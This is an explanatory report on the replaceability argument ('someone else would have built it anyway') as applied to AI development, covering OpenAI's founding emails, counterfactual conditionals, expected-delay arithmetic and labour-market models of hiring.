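# The replaceability argument: "someone else would have built it anyway"

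## The argument and its premises

The replaceability argument is that if I decline to do something, somebody else will do it, so my choice changes little. People apply it to jobs, donations and inventions, and in artificial intelligence it played a part in the founding of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If "it's going to happen anyway", he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", staffed by many of the top fifty or so people in the field and run through some sort of nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world. Musk replied that this was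 "probably worth a conversation".

The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and the company, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it in full. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI (2024) dates the lab's public announcement to December 2015, soon after the email.

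Altman's few lines combine a forecast (AI will come), a claim about who would otherwise build it (Google), and a recommendation (so let us do it). Starting with a simpler case makes them easier to separate.

### Direct and counterfactual impact

The usual illustration is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. It comes from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, and is restated in its *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015). On a naive count, the surgeon has saved 100 lives. That count is her **direct impact**, meaning everything a person or organisation visibly does, with no allowance for what would have happened without them. But if she had turned the job down, the hospital would probably have hired another surgeon, and most of the patients would have lived anyway.

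Her **counterfactual impact** is the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened if she had not. Suppose the other surgeon would have saved 90 of the patients. Then

counterfactual impact = 100 − 90 = 10 lives.

**Replaceability** is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing if a given person or lab had not. In this example, replaceability is high, and the **substitute** (the one who would have acted instead) is the other surgeon.

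Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Replaceability* (jefftk, 2012) applies the same calculation to a whole career. A surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from age 25 to 70, saves about 4,000 people. If she gets sick of the job and retires at 47, her colleagues work somewhat more until the hospital finds a replacement, and other surgeons save the 2,000 or so people she would have treated. The difference she makes by choosing surgery therefore depends on how her record compares with her substitute's. If she would save 4,400 people over a career and the substitute 4,000, her choice saves 400 more people. If she would save only 3,600, her choice in effect leads to 400 more deaths.

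Direct and counterfactual impact can differ in sign as well as size. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of an eager bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives an injured person with CPR, but permanently damages the person's spine. The bystander's direct impact was to save a life, but because the paramedics would have brought about a full recovery, the counterfactual impact was a spinal injury.

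Replaceability applies to more than jobs. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good with evidence and reasoning, defines it by comparing the holder of a post with the next most likely candidate, then extends it to donations (would someone else have filled the charity's funding gap?) and fundraising (would the donor have given anyway?). In all these cases, making a difference means bringing about good things that would not otherwise have happened, as 80,000 Hours' *Just what is making a difference* puts it. The replaceability argument applies the same idea to harm.

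### The five steps

Written out in full, the argument has three premises about the world, a conclusion about the size of one's effect, and a moral conclusion:

1. Someone else would have done it.
2. They would have done it about as soon, and with about the same result.
3. Whether they do it does not depend on my choice.
4. So my choice changes little.
5. So I bear little responsibility for what follows, or may take part.

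Step 1 depends on what "it" refers to. That someone would have built advanced AI is a much safer claim than that someone would have founded a second well-funded research lab in 2015, and a speaker can move from the first claim to the second without noticing. The step also depends on a view of what progress requires. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Musk in February 2016 that the field still lacked key ideas, that "powerful ideas are produced by top people", and that computing power mattered less. By July 2017 he was writing that, judging by history, somebody would find the right algorithms given enough hardware to run the right experiments. (Both emails are in the collection OpenAI released.) On his earlier view a few people are hard to replace, but on his later view almost any group with enough computers might replace them.

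Step 2 makes two claims, one about timing and one about the result, and either can be false when the other is true. If a company builds a capability two years before anyone else would have, step 1 is true, but the company has still changed what happens in those two years. **Acceleration** is how much earlier a given AI capability arrives because of a decision. The claim about the result covers everything else that might vary with the builder, such as how carefully they test the system, whom they sell it to, and who controls it.

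In one sense, step 3 is plainly false of the surgeon, since her substitute operates on those patients only because she does not. The argument requires only that her choice not change what others do beyond filling the gap. That is a fair assumption for a hospital post but a large one for a company in a race, where a new competitor may lead the existing ones to hire faster and spend more. An **induced response** is anything rivals and investors do because of a decision. If the induced response is large, the world without the decision would differ from the actual one by more than the absence of a single company.

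If the first three steps hold, step 4 follows almost by subtraction, except for the word "little". 80,000 Hours pointed out that the argument shows only that a person's true effect is less than their direct impact, not how much less. If the direct impact is very harmful and the true effect is half of it, the person still does a lot of harm. This matters more in AI than in surgery, at least to people who think AI could kill millions, because they cannot dismiss even a one per cent share of that effect as small.

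Step 5 introduces responsibility, which does not appear in steps 1 to 4. It therefore needs a further moral premise, roughly that people are responsible only for the difference they make. Many who accept the first four steps reject that premise.

This report tests steps 1 and 2 in the sections on hiring, on scientists who died or left, and on founding a lab. It tests step 3 in "When one developer's choice changes what the others do". It deals with step 4 in the sections on measuring a decision's effect and on dividing credit and blame, and with step 5 in "Whether replaceability excuses taking part".

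### A prediction, an excuse and a reason to join

People who say "someone else would have built it anyway" may be doing any of three things, and each requires different steps in the argument.

Some are only making a prediction. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, and that if one company does not build it, others will do so "nearly as fast". This is a current form of steps 1 and 2, though with "nearly" he concedes a small delay, to which he attaches no number. He adds that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped together, authoritarian countries would keep going. This claim needs separate support, because the argument about a single company assumes that its rivals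 carry on. Yet he also thinks that denying authoritarian countries chips and chip-making equipment could slow them by a few years, and that democracies could use the time to build more carefully. So even on his account the date can be changed, though not by much through one company's restraint or a voluntary halt among democracies.

Others use the words as an excuse. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, said that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse it. Fortune (2023) quoted him as consoling himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". This is the whole argument down to step 5, but Hinton keeps some distance from it by calling it an excuse. If he fully believed the last step, he would have little to regret and would not need consoling.

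Even early advocates of the argument did not claim that taking a harmful job makes no difference. *The replaceability effect*, an undated post from the first years of 80,000 Hours, asks whether someone may become an investment banker in order to give the money away, assuming that banking does harm. Plenty of people want the job, so somebody will take it regardless. The post concludes that the harm of taking it is "somewhat less than it first appears", but that there is "still a harm", so one should take the job only to do something pretty good with it. 80,000 Hours later placed less weight on replaceability in general, and said that people misuse the idea when they ignore either the harm or the good a job does on the grounds that someone else would have done it.

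The replaceability argument applies to benefits as well as harms. If an AI company discounts the damage its models do because rivals would have released similar ones, it must also discount the medical discoveries and saved labour at the same rate, unless it can show why rivals would have matched the harms but not the benefits. Almost any project will look good if its developer counts all of its benefits but only the harms that would not have happened otherwise.

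The last use of the argument is as a reason to join in, because it would be better for me to build the technology than for them to. Altman gave Musk this reason when he wrote that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. A month later he told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the project. In February 2016, Musk wrote that a win for DeepMind, Google's AI lab, would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Anthropic gives a similar reason for its own existence in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), which sets out the values it wants its models to have. "If powerful AI is coming regardless", it says, the company believes it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave that ground to developers who care less about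 safety.

This reasoning works only if the substitute would be worse, which strictly contradicts step 2. If Google would have built the same thing at the same time with the same result, getting there first gains nothing and Altman's proposal has no point. If getting there first does gain something, the choice of builder matters and step 4 is false. A founder therefore cannot excuse the harm by saying it would have happened just the same without the company and also credit the company for the good, at least not when both claims are about the same outcome.

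One version of the argument is consistent, and I suspect most people in the industry have it in mind. It keeps step 2's claim that AI arrives at about the same date whoever builds it, but drops the claim that the results are the same, because how safe AI is and who controls it depend on the builder. The founder's counterfactual impact is then the difference between the results if the founder builds it and the results if someone else does. Like the 400-life difference between Kaufman's two surgeons, this impact can be negative.

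That makes the argument depend entirely on a comparison that the person making it is badly placed to judge. Kaufman warned that people tend to be optimistic about their own abilities. The would-be banker in the 80,000 Hours post could at least point to something checkable, a plan to give away half of a banker's income, whereas the top fifth of spenders give about 0.4 per cent of what they spend. The same post also claims that an ethically motivated banker would make better choices, which is harder to check, and it admits that being more skilled than one's substitute might be bad in an industry that does harm.

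OpenAI's founders had no figure of that sort, and people around them disputed the comparison almost at once. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers told Musk that the lab's plan to publish its work openly was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. By September 2017, two years after Altman's email, the founders themselves no longer agreed on which of them would be better than the substitute. That month Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote to Musk, in an email that Internal Tech Emails also reproduces, about control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They said they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. But they wrote that the company structure then under discussion would give Musk himself a path to "unilateral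 absolute control over the AGI", even though he had said he did not want it.

Step 5 also draws two conclusions, that one bears little responsibility and that one may take part, and it is possible to accept the second without the first, as Askell and Carlsmith do. They call Anthropic's strategy a bet that taking part is better than abstaining, and concede that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure. They then write, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless."

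### Jobs, labs and releases

The argument also changes with the decision it is about, mainly because the substitute changes.

For someone considering a job at an AI company, the substitute is the next candidate, and the case looks most like the surgeon's. An engineer could be replaceable in two ways. The company may hire someone just as good, or, if it can't, a rival may produce what the company fails to produce. Either would make the engineer's effect on the arrival of AI small, but the first requires evidence about hiring and the second requires evidence about competition between firms.

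Only the second chance applies to a founder, since a new lab has no vacancy to fill and no list of runners-up. Google was already working on AI in 2015, which supports the claim that AI was coming, but it doesn't show that anyone else was about to assemble that group of researchers or back a promised billion dollars as Musk did. Whether the people and money would otherwise have gone to similar work is discussed in "Founding a lab: would the money and ideas have gone elsewhere?".

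A company deciding whether to release a model or pause already has the staff and computers, and the rivals who would take its place may be close behind. Holding back then usually means delay, so the claim about timing in step 2 matters more than whether anyone else would ever take the same step. The reasoning here tends to combine the prediction that others will go ahead with the reason for taking part. Anthropic (2026) argued in version 3.0 of its safety policy, issued in February, that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

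## Measuring the difference one decision makes

People who say that someone else would have built a thing often point out that someone else did build one. That is a fact about what happened, and step 1 is a claim about what would have happened. Philosophers of language illustrate the difference with two sentences about the murder of John F. Kennedy:

- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
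- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

"If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is an **indicative conditional**, which concerns what actually happened, given what we know. It is true because we know somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is a **counterfactual conditional**, which concerns how things would have gone if something had been different. It is false if Oswald acted alone and no second gunman was waiting, because Kennedy would then have survived.

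David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) and Khoo's *On Indicative and Subjunctive Conditionals* (2015) both credit the pair to the philosopher Ernest Adams. *Notes to Counterfactuals*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the sentences Adams published in 1970 were instead about whether Kennedy would be alive today. Adams held that "if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, Kennedy would be alive today" is justified and that "if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, Kennedy is alive today" is not.

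Suppose one AI lab releases a new kind of model and a rival releases something similar eight months later. The indicative claim is now safe, since if the first lab didn't build such a model, someone else did. The counterfactual claim, that someone else would have built one if the first lab hadn't, is still uncertain. The rival may have been working on its model all along, or it may have started only because the first lab had shown that the idea worked. The release dates would be the same either way, so settling the question requires evidence from before the first release, such as a prototype or a budget that the rival had already approved.

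People who are still deciding use the future tense: "If you don't do it, someone else will." Philosophers disagree about how to classify such sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) classifies them as indicatives but acknowledges that they turn into counterfactuals very easily. For example, I warn you about a building, "If you go in, you will get hurt." You stay outside, the roof falls in, and I say, "If you had gone in, you would have got hurt." Someone deciding whether to decline needs to know what would follow from declining, so the counterfactual is the one to test, however the original sentence is classified.

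### What to hold fixed

On the most popular theory, which Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed, a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in the closest possible worlds where its first half holds. The closest worlds are those that differ from ours as little as the supposition allows. Deciding which facts to carry over from our world is difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains this with an example from Nelson Goodman, who raised the problem in 1947: "If I had struck this match, it would have lit." To judge that, we keep the oxygen in the room and the dryness of the match, but we can't keep the fact that the match never lit. Goodman couldn't find a rule for choosing which facts to keep that didn't rely on other counterfactuals.

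The same difficulty arises in estimating how AI would have developed without OpenAI. The estimate should include Google's research plans as of 2015, but some of Google's spending in 2023 may have been a response to OpenAI. Including that part would understate the difference OpenAI made.

The meaning of a counterfactual also depends on context. The philosopher W. V. Quine observed that one can say Julius Caesar would have used the atom bomb if he had been in charge during the Korean War, or that he would have used catapults. Which sounds right depends on whether the conversation is about his ruthlessness or his weapons. "If OpenAI had never existed" is also ambiguous, since its founders might have stayed in their old jobs or started a different lab a year later. Two people can agree on every fact and still get different answers because they have different alternatives in mind, so an estimate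 should specify what the person or lab would have done instead, and from what date.

### "Someone else might"

In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, the published notes of his course, the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo (2026) advises students to replace "will" with "might" in "if you don't do it, someone else will". He has argued against the phrase since October 2015, when he kept his students after a lecture on the day of a careers fair to talk about how employers might press them to act against their own judgment. That talk grew into the course.

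His practical reasons are good. Few people have a mathematician's training, so a few refusals are enough to stop a job. A substitute may be hard to find, slow to bring on board, or less good at the work. Technical work is also difficult to hand over, and nearly impossible if nobody from the old team is there to explain it. These are reasons to doubt both step 1 (that anyone else would do it) and step 2 (that they would do it as soon and with the same result).

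Chiodo also makes a logical argument, which is weaker. He writes that the employer's sentence is logically equivalent to "If no-one else does it, you will", and that this is absurd. The derivation comes from an exercise for undergraduates by Chiodo, Müller and Shah (2023), in *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics*. It uses contraposition, which turns "if A, then C" into "if not C, then not A", where A is "you don't do it" and C is "someone else does".

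Contraposition is valid for the material conditional, the "if" used in mathematics, where "if A, then C" means only "either not A, or C". On that reading, the employer has said "either you will do it or someone else will". The contrapositive is equivalent and isn't absurd, since it is true whenever anybody does the task. An employee who gives in makes the employer's sentence true, even if nobody else would have done the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the oddities of this conditional cause little trouble in mathematics but are hard to tolerate in ordinary matters. On this reading, for example, someone who thinks the Republicans will probably lose an election would have to think it likely that, if they win, they will double income tax.

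A counterfactual describes what would happen if the employee refused, but on Lewis and Stalnaker's theory, contraposition is not valid for such conditionals. In Lewis's example, Olga went to a party and Boris did not. Boris wanted to go but stayed home to avoid Olga, who was keen to see him. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone. It doesn't follow that if Olga had not gone, Boris would not have gone, because with her away, he would have attended.

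Suppose Ann refuses a task on principle, and Ben, who has no objection, does it. Her employer was right that if Ann didn't do it, someone else would. But if Ben had been ill and nobody else had been free, Ann would still have refused, so "If no one else does it, you will" is false of her. Chiodo's two sentences are therefore equivalent only on a reading that makes both harmless. The sentence he derives is absurd only if it is read in a way that makes the two no longer equivalent. Chiodo and colleagues come close to this point when they remark that "if" usually implies a causal link in English but not in mathematics.

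Some philosophers defend contraposition for counterfactuals. They hold that a counterfactual is true only if its second half is true in every relevant possibility where its first half is, and that cases like Boris and Olga seem to be counterexamples only because the relevant possibilities change from one sentence to the next. On their view, once we take seriously the possibility that Ben is ill, the employer's sentence becomes false. This is close to Chiodo and colleagues' main objection, that the employer assumes the task will get done. That objection is a good one, and it can be made without the contrapositive.

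They explain it with a bag that holds one red sock and nine blue ones, from which ten people may each draw a sock. If all ten draw and you don't get the red one, someone else will. If some people don't draw, the red sock may stay in the bag. Suppose you draw a blue sock and only three other people draw from the remaining nine. The chance that one of them gets the red sock is three in nine. Even if the other nine people all draw, your refusal to take part leaves one sock in the bag, which lowers the chance that anybody draws the red one from 100 to 90 per cent.

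Saying that someone else "might" have built it is therefore too vague to be much use. Chiodo and colleagues say the chance of a substitute is high for an easy task that a billion people could do and many would want to. For specialised work, they suggest it could be as low as one in a hundred billion. That figure is far too low for a frontier model, which several companies are competing to build, but it would be equally careless to treat a substitute as certain.

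Philosophers disagree about whether a counterfactual can have a probability in this way. Most people say there is a 50 per cent chance that a fair coin would have landed heads if someone had flipped it, and that answer is good enough for practical purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* treats this judgment as evidence about what such sentences mean. Philosophers who think a counterfactual is true only if its second half holds in every relevant possibility seem committed to saying the chance is zero, and they have not yet convincingly explained why most people say 50 per cent.

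### Expected delay

Let p be the chance that a substitute steps in if someone declines. Let d be the delay if there is a substitute, and D the much longer delay if there is none and the field has to reach the same result by some slower route. With probability p the result comes d later than it would have, and with probability 1 − p it comes D later. The average, weighted by those chances, is

expected delay = p·d + (1 − p)·D.

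As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a substitute is 90 per cent likely and would take two extra months, and that without one the delay would be 24 months. Then

expected delay = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 24 = 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2 months.

If the person goes ahead, the expected acceleration is 4.2 months. More than half of that comes from the unlikely case in which no substitute appears. Estimating the effect at two months, because a substitute would almost certainly appear and need two months, leaves out this larger part.

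The answer is also sensitive to p. Here are the same invented delays with different chances of a substitute:

| Chance of a substitute (p) | p·d, in months | (1 − p)·D, in months | Expected delay, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.24 | 2.22 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.90 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.80 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 13.0 |

Each percentage-point drop in p adds (D − d)/100 to the expected delay, here 0.22 months, or about a week. Lowering p from 95 to 80 per cent more than doubles the expected delay, and I doubt that anyone judging what a rival would have done can tell those two chances apart. Even when p is very high, the expected delay can be considerable if D is long. With p at 99 per cent and D at 20 years, it is about 4.4 months, slightly more than in the original example.

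One way to estimate p is to count the possible substitutes. If there are n of them, and each would independently step in with probability q, then p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With ten candidates at 20 per cent each (again invented), p is about 0.89, and with three it is about 0.49. Independence is a strong assumption, because candidates who have the same training and read the same evidence may all decline for the same reason, which makes it more likely that nobody steps in. Chiodo recommends that teams arrange this deliberately by agreeing in advance that if one member objects to a task, none of the others will take it on.

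The average delay can also be a poor guide to whether refusing would prevent harm. Chiodo points out that a long enough delay can be as good as prevention, because a software flaw may be exploitable only for a certain period, or a change of political leadership may end the demand for a surveillance tool. Suppose that in the example above the work is useful only if it is ready within six months of the original date. Refusing then has a one in ten chance of preventing the harm altogether, because the delay will be either two months, which changes nothing, or 24, which makes the work useless. The expected delay of 4.2 months obscures that chance because it is shorter than six months.

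### Differences that a date leaves out

A substitute may also do the thing differently. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that timing doesn't matter and that one can put a number on the harm. If I do the work it causes harm H, and if a substitute does it the harm is S. The harm that my choice adds is

H − p·S.

Suppose, as an invented example, that I would cause H = 100 units of harm by building it, and that the probability of someone else building it if I didn't is p = 0.9. If the substitute is more careful than I am and would cause 80 units, my going ahead adds 100 − (0.9 × 80) = 28 units of expected harm. If the substitute is more reckless and would cause 120, it adds 100 − (0.9 × 120) = −8 units, so going ahead slightly reduces the expected harm.

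If I would do harm H, and a substitute who would do harm S appears with probability p when I step aside, the break-even point is where S equals H divided by p. With p at 0.9, the substitute has to be about 11 per cent worse than I am before taking its place does any good, and with p at 0.5 it has to be twice as bad. Altman and Anthropic have both bet that it is better for them to build AI than to leave it to others, and the formula shows how much worse the others would have to be for that bet to be right. Being a little better than the next company is not enough if there is a fair chance that the next company would not have appeared.

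The subtraction also requires that the substitute act only if I don't. This holds for an operation, since two surgeons don't both remove the same appendix, but two AI labs can each release a model. If the rival releases its reckless model whatever I do, my careful model is added to it rather than replacing it. I then add all the harm my model causes, minus any harm I prevent by taking business or influence away from the rival.

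Some differences can't be measured this way. OpenAI's founders were worried about who would control the most capable systems, which can't be converted into months. The comparison should also include what the substitute does instead. 80,000 Hours observes that when one person takes a job, the person who would otherwise have had it is free to work elsewhere, with "complicated ripple effects". For example, an engineer who takes a post at one lab may send the runner-up to another. Comparing how the two would do in that post therefore captures only part of the difference between a world where the engineer takes it and one where the runner-up does.

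### Whether the delay lasts

Even if a decision delays one result by 4.2 months, everything after it may not be delayed by the same amount. A powerful AI system needs both research ideas and enough computing power, so it can't arrive until both are ready. Suppose the ideas would be ready in month 30 and the chips in month 36 (also invented numbers). A four-month delay to the ideas moves them to month 34, and the system still arrives in month 36. A ten-month delay moves them to month 40, and the system arrives four months late. In this example, the first six months of any delay to the ideas don't delay the system, and a lab that speeds up the ideas doesn't make the system arrive sooner.

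This is a serious argument that individual decisions matter less than they seem to, and it is strongest for early research. But it holds only if the decision doesn't affect when the chips arrive, which is doubtful. Companies build chip factories and data centres because investors expect AI to be profitable, and investors expect this partly because of what AI can already do. A lab that demonstrates an impressive model a year early may bring forward the computing power as well as the ideas.

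Delaying a product also does not necessarily delay the technology behind it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. If it had held ChatGPT until March, the public would have lost four months of use, but work on GPT-4 could have continued. The effect on later systems depends on how much the money and talent that entered the field were drawn by the timing of ChatGPT's release rather than by the quality of the models, which waiting would not have changed. Governments would also have started paying attention later, so anyone hoping to use the delay for regulation would have lost some of the extra time.

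If the speed of AI progress depends only on how good AI already is, starting four months late makes each milestone exactly four months late. This holds even though AI helps to build better AI, which people sometimes give as a reason that delays compound. The gap in capability at any given date keeps widening, but the delay stays at four months. For the delay to grow, it has to harm the field in some other way, such as by making investors lose patience and leave. If computing power keeps accumulating in the meantime, the delay shrinks, because the late starters have more to work with.

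Catching up rapidly may also be dangerous. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes "compute overhangs" among the ways a pause in AI development could backfire. An overhang is computing power that builds up while developers hold back, making progress more explosive when they start again. Capabilities would then arrive later but more suddenly, and people might have less time to adapt between one step and the next.

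### How small is "little"?

Step 4 concludes that one's choice changes little, but a small fraction of a large effect can still matter. In the expected-delay example, the effect is a delay of 24 months if there is no chance of a substitute and an expected 4.2 months if the chance is 90 per cent, so replaceability removes more than four-fifths of it. If the system would cause 1,000 deaths a month from the day it arrived (an invented figure, like the others), and the delay is not later made up, the remaining 4.2 months would prevent an expected 4,200 deaths.

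Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours warned that half of a large harm is still a large harm. In the example, the effect falls to half its full size only when the chance of a substitute reaches about 55 per cent. It becomes small enough to ignore only if a quick substitute is almost certain or the harm is small to begin with. Todd thought that people could seldom know enough to be sure of this, and suggested that those considering a job ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them.

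## Hiring: how much work is lost when one person declines

If an employer's first choice declines, it may hire the runner-up and lose only the difference between the two candidates' work. Or it may leave the post empty, or raise the pay until somebody quits another job to fill it. Models of replaceability in hiring differ mainly in which of these outcomes they predict, and in what they predict will happen to the person who didn't get the job.

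### One candidate for another

In the simplest model, used in the surgeon example, a person's impact is the work they do minus the work their substitute would have done. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, set out this model for career choice in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines a graduate called Sophie who could work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country and save ten lives a week. If her substitute would save nine, her counterfactual impact is one life a week.

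MacAskill admits in a footnote that replacement can be much more complicated than this. When he estimates in the same paper how much good a typical graduate does in charity work, he assumes that half of it would happen anyway, rather than the nine-tenths in Sophie's example. On that assumption, Sophie saves five lives a week instead of one.

The model also assumes that the substitute would otherwise do nothing. Suppose that when Sophie takes the job, the other doctor goes to a second charity, fills a post that would have stayed empty, and saves eight lives a week there. Together they save 18. Had Sophie declined and left medicine, the other doctor would have taken the first job and saved nine. Her choice therefore adds nine lives a week, although she saves only one more than the other doctor would have in the same job.

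### The chain of replacements

More often, someone else would have taken the second post and now has to look elsewhere too. In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) calls the single subtraction the "Simple Analysis" and criticises it for missing this chain of displaced candidates. He proposes adding up the effect at each step instead.

The sum has a convenient property. Suppose a recruit joins Lab A and does 1.2 units of research a year (an invented measure, as are all the numbers in this example). The runner-up, who would have done 1.15, goes to Lab B instead and displaces someone who would have done 1.1. That person goes to Lab C and displaces someone who would have done 1.0 and who now leaves AI. If each person is equally productive at every lab, the gains are

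(1.2 − 1.15) + (1.15 − 1.1) + (1.1 − 1.0) = 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 units.

The middle terms cancel, so for the field as a whole, the recruit should be compared with the last person squeezed out, who may be much weaker than the runner-up. Assuming simple replacement would have given 0.05, a quarter of the true figure.

Sometimes nobody is displaced, because the chain ends in a job that would have gone unfilled. The EA Forum post *counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives the example of machine-learning experts willing to work for a government or a small charity. Even if several people apply for the job such an expert takes, one of the others can then fill a vacancy elsewhere. In the earlier example, the field would gain the full 1.2 units.

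The chain can also lead out of the field. Another post, *replaceability with differing priorities*, suggests giving the later links less weight if the displaced people move to work one cares less about. For someone worried about AI, some links may even be harmful and others beneficial, as when an engineer who loses a capabilities job (work that makes models more powerful) takes a safety job instead.

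In practice, no one can follow a chain like this very far. The recruit's old employer also has a vacancy to fill, which starts a second chain running the other way.

### Supply and demand

Economists avoid tracing the chain by asking what happens on average. In 2014 MacAskill and Todd asked Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan what mainstream economics implies about the number of jobs that come into being when one more person joins a labour market. The answer, in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, is a number between zero and one that depends on two elasticities. An **elasticity** is the percentage by which supply or demand changes when a price or wage changes by one per cent. Write e_s for the elasticity of supply (how readily workers come and go as pay changes) and e_d for the elasticity of demand (how readily employers hire more people as pay falls), both as positive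 numbers. Then

extra jobs per new worker = e_d / (e_s + e_d).

In a field with 1,000 workers where both elasticities are 1, one more person looking for work pushes pay down by 0.05 per cent. At the lower pay, employers want 0.05 per cent more staff, which is half a job, and 0.05 per cent of the existing workers, or half a person, leave for other work. The half job and the half vacancy together make room for the newcomer. With other elasticities, pay falls until the new jobs and the departures again add up to one, and the formula gives the share that consists of new jobs, which does not depend on the size of the field.

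If employers want the same number of people whatever the pay, e_d is zero and the newcomer adds no jobs. If they will hire everyone available at the going rate, e_d is infinite and the newcomer adds one job. On the supply side, the newcomer adds one job if the existing workers will stay whatever happens to their pay, and none if the slightest pay cut sends them elsewhere. When the elasticities of supply and demand are equal, the newcomer adds 0.5 jobs.

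Losing half a job here means a one in two chance of losing a whole one. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan argues that companies adjust hiring in jumps, and any one applicant may trigger the next jump. This is a reply to the objection that no company changes its hiring plan because one person applied. If a thousand extra workers would change hiring and one usually wouldn't, each of them still has on average a thousandth of the effect. Christiano (2013), in *Economics of small changes*, makes the same point about small changes in general.

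The post then works through several types of industry:

| Type of work | Examples | Extra jobs per entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of places | Medical school, training as a barrister in Britain | Close to 0 |
| Skills that transfer easily to other industries | Banking, consultancy | Less than 0.5 |
| Workers strongly prefer the field | Charities | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 |
| Highly specialised, with employers short of candidates | GiveWell, which evaluates charities | Close to 1 |

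These are reasoned guesses, since economists have seldom measured the elasticities for single industries, and the estimates that exist can differ widely. One study of nurses estimated the elasticity of supply to an individual hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one estimated it at about 0.1. If the hospital's elasticity of demand were 1 (an assumption for illustration), one more nurse would add between 0.2 and 0.4 jobs using the first study's estimates and 0.9 using the second's.

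The answer can also change over a single career. A student who takes a place at medical school displaces another applicant, because the number of places is fixed. Once qualified, that person works in a more ordinary job market, and O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thinks that staying in it adds about half a doctor to the workforce.

### Threshold hiring

Some employers use **threshold hiring**, which means they hire everyone who meets a set standard instead of filling a fixed number of posts. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, describes the trading firm Jane Street as taking as many qualified people as it can find. If someone declines a job at such a firm, the firm has one person fewer. In the formula, e_d is infinite and the answer is 1.

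Kuhn concedes that this may be irrational, because a firm so short of people should probably spend more on recruiting. But he thinks a firm with high profit margins can stay irrational for a long time, and that someone choosing a job should base the decision on what employers do rather than what they ought to do. He also argues that hiring is too opaque for anyone to work out the counterfactual properly.

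Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered in the comments that somebody had to set the threshold. A firm hires people who will make it more money than they cost, and how much the next trader can make depends on how many traders the industry already has. The hiring standard rises as people enter finance and falls as they leave, which offsets part of each person's effect. A firm may therefore appear to be hiring everyone above a threshold, even though supply and demand across the industry determine where that threshold is. Christiano accepted that hiring is opaque but didn't see why that should favour the view that one more applicant means one more job.

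The amount of work lost when someone declines a job can depend on the period considered. Recruiters apply the current hiring standard, so when someone declines today, the firm loses nearly a whole worker's output. It may take years for the standard to fall and let the firm hire people it would have rejected. The long run probably matters more for a career in finance, but for someone worried about an AI model due next year, a standard that falls in three years comes too late to replace much of the lost work.

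In a reply to the same post, Todd put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8 extra jobs. He added that fields have diminishing returns, so the thousandth doctor achieves less than the tenth.

### What the lab gains and what the field gains

The formula counts jobs and takes all workers to be equally good. To allow for a difference in skill, suppose a recruit to an AI lab produces 1.2 units of research and a marginal worker (someone who only just gets hired) produces 1.0. If the two elasticities are equal, the recruit creates half a job and displaces half a marginal worker. The lab's gain is

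1.2 − (0.5 × 1.0) = 0.7 units.

The recruit's direct impact is 1.2 units, and simple replacement would give 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2. The two are the extreme cases of the same calculation:

| Extra jobs per recruit | Marginal workers displaced | Lab's gain, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (simple replacement) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 (threshold hiring) | 0 | 1.2 |

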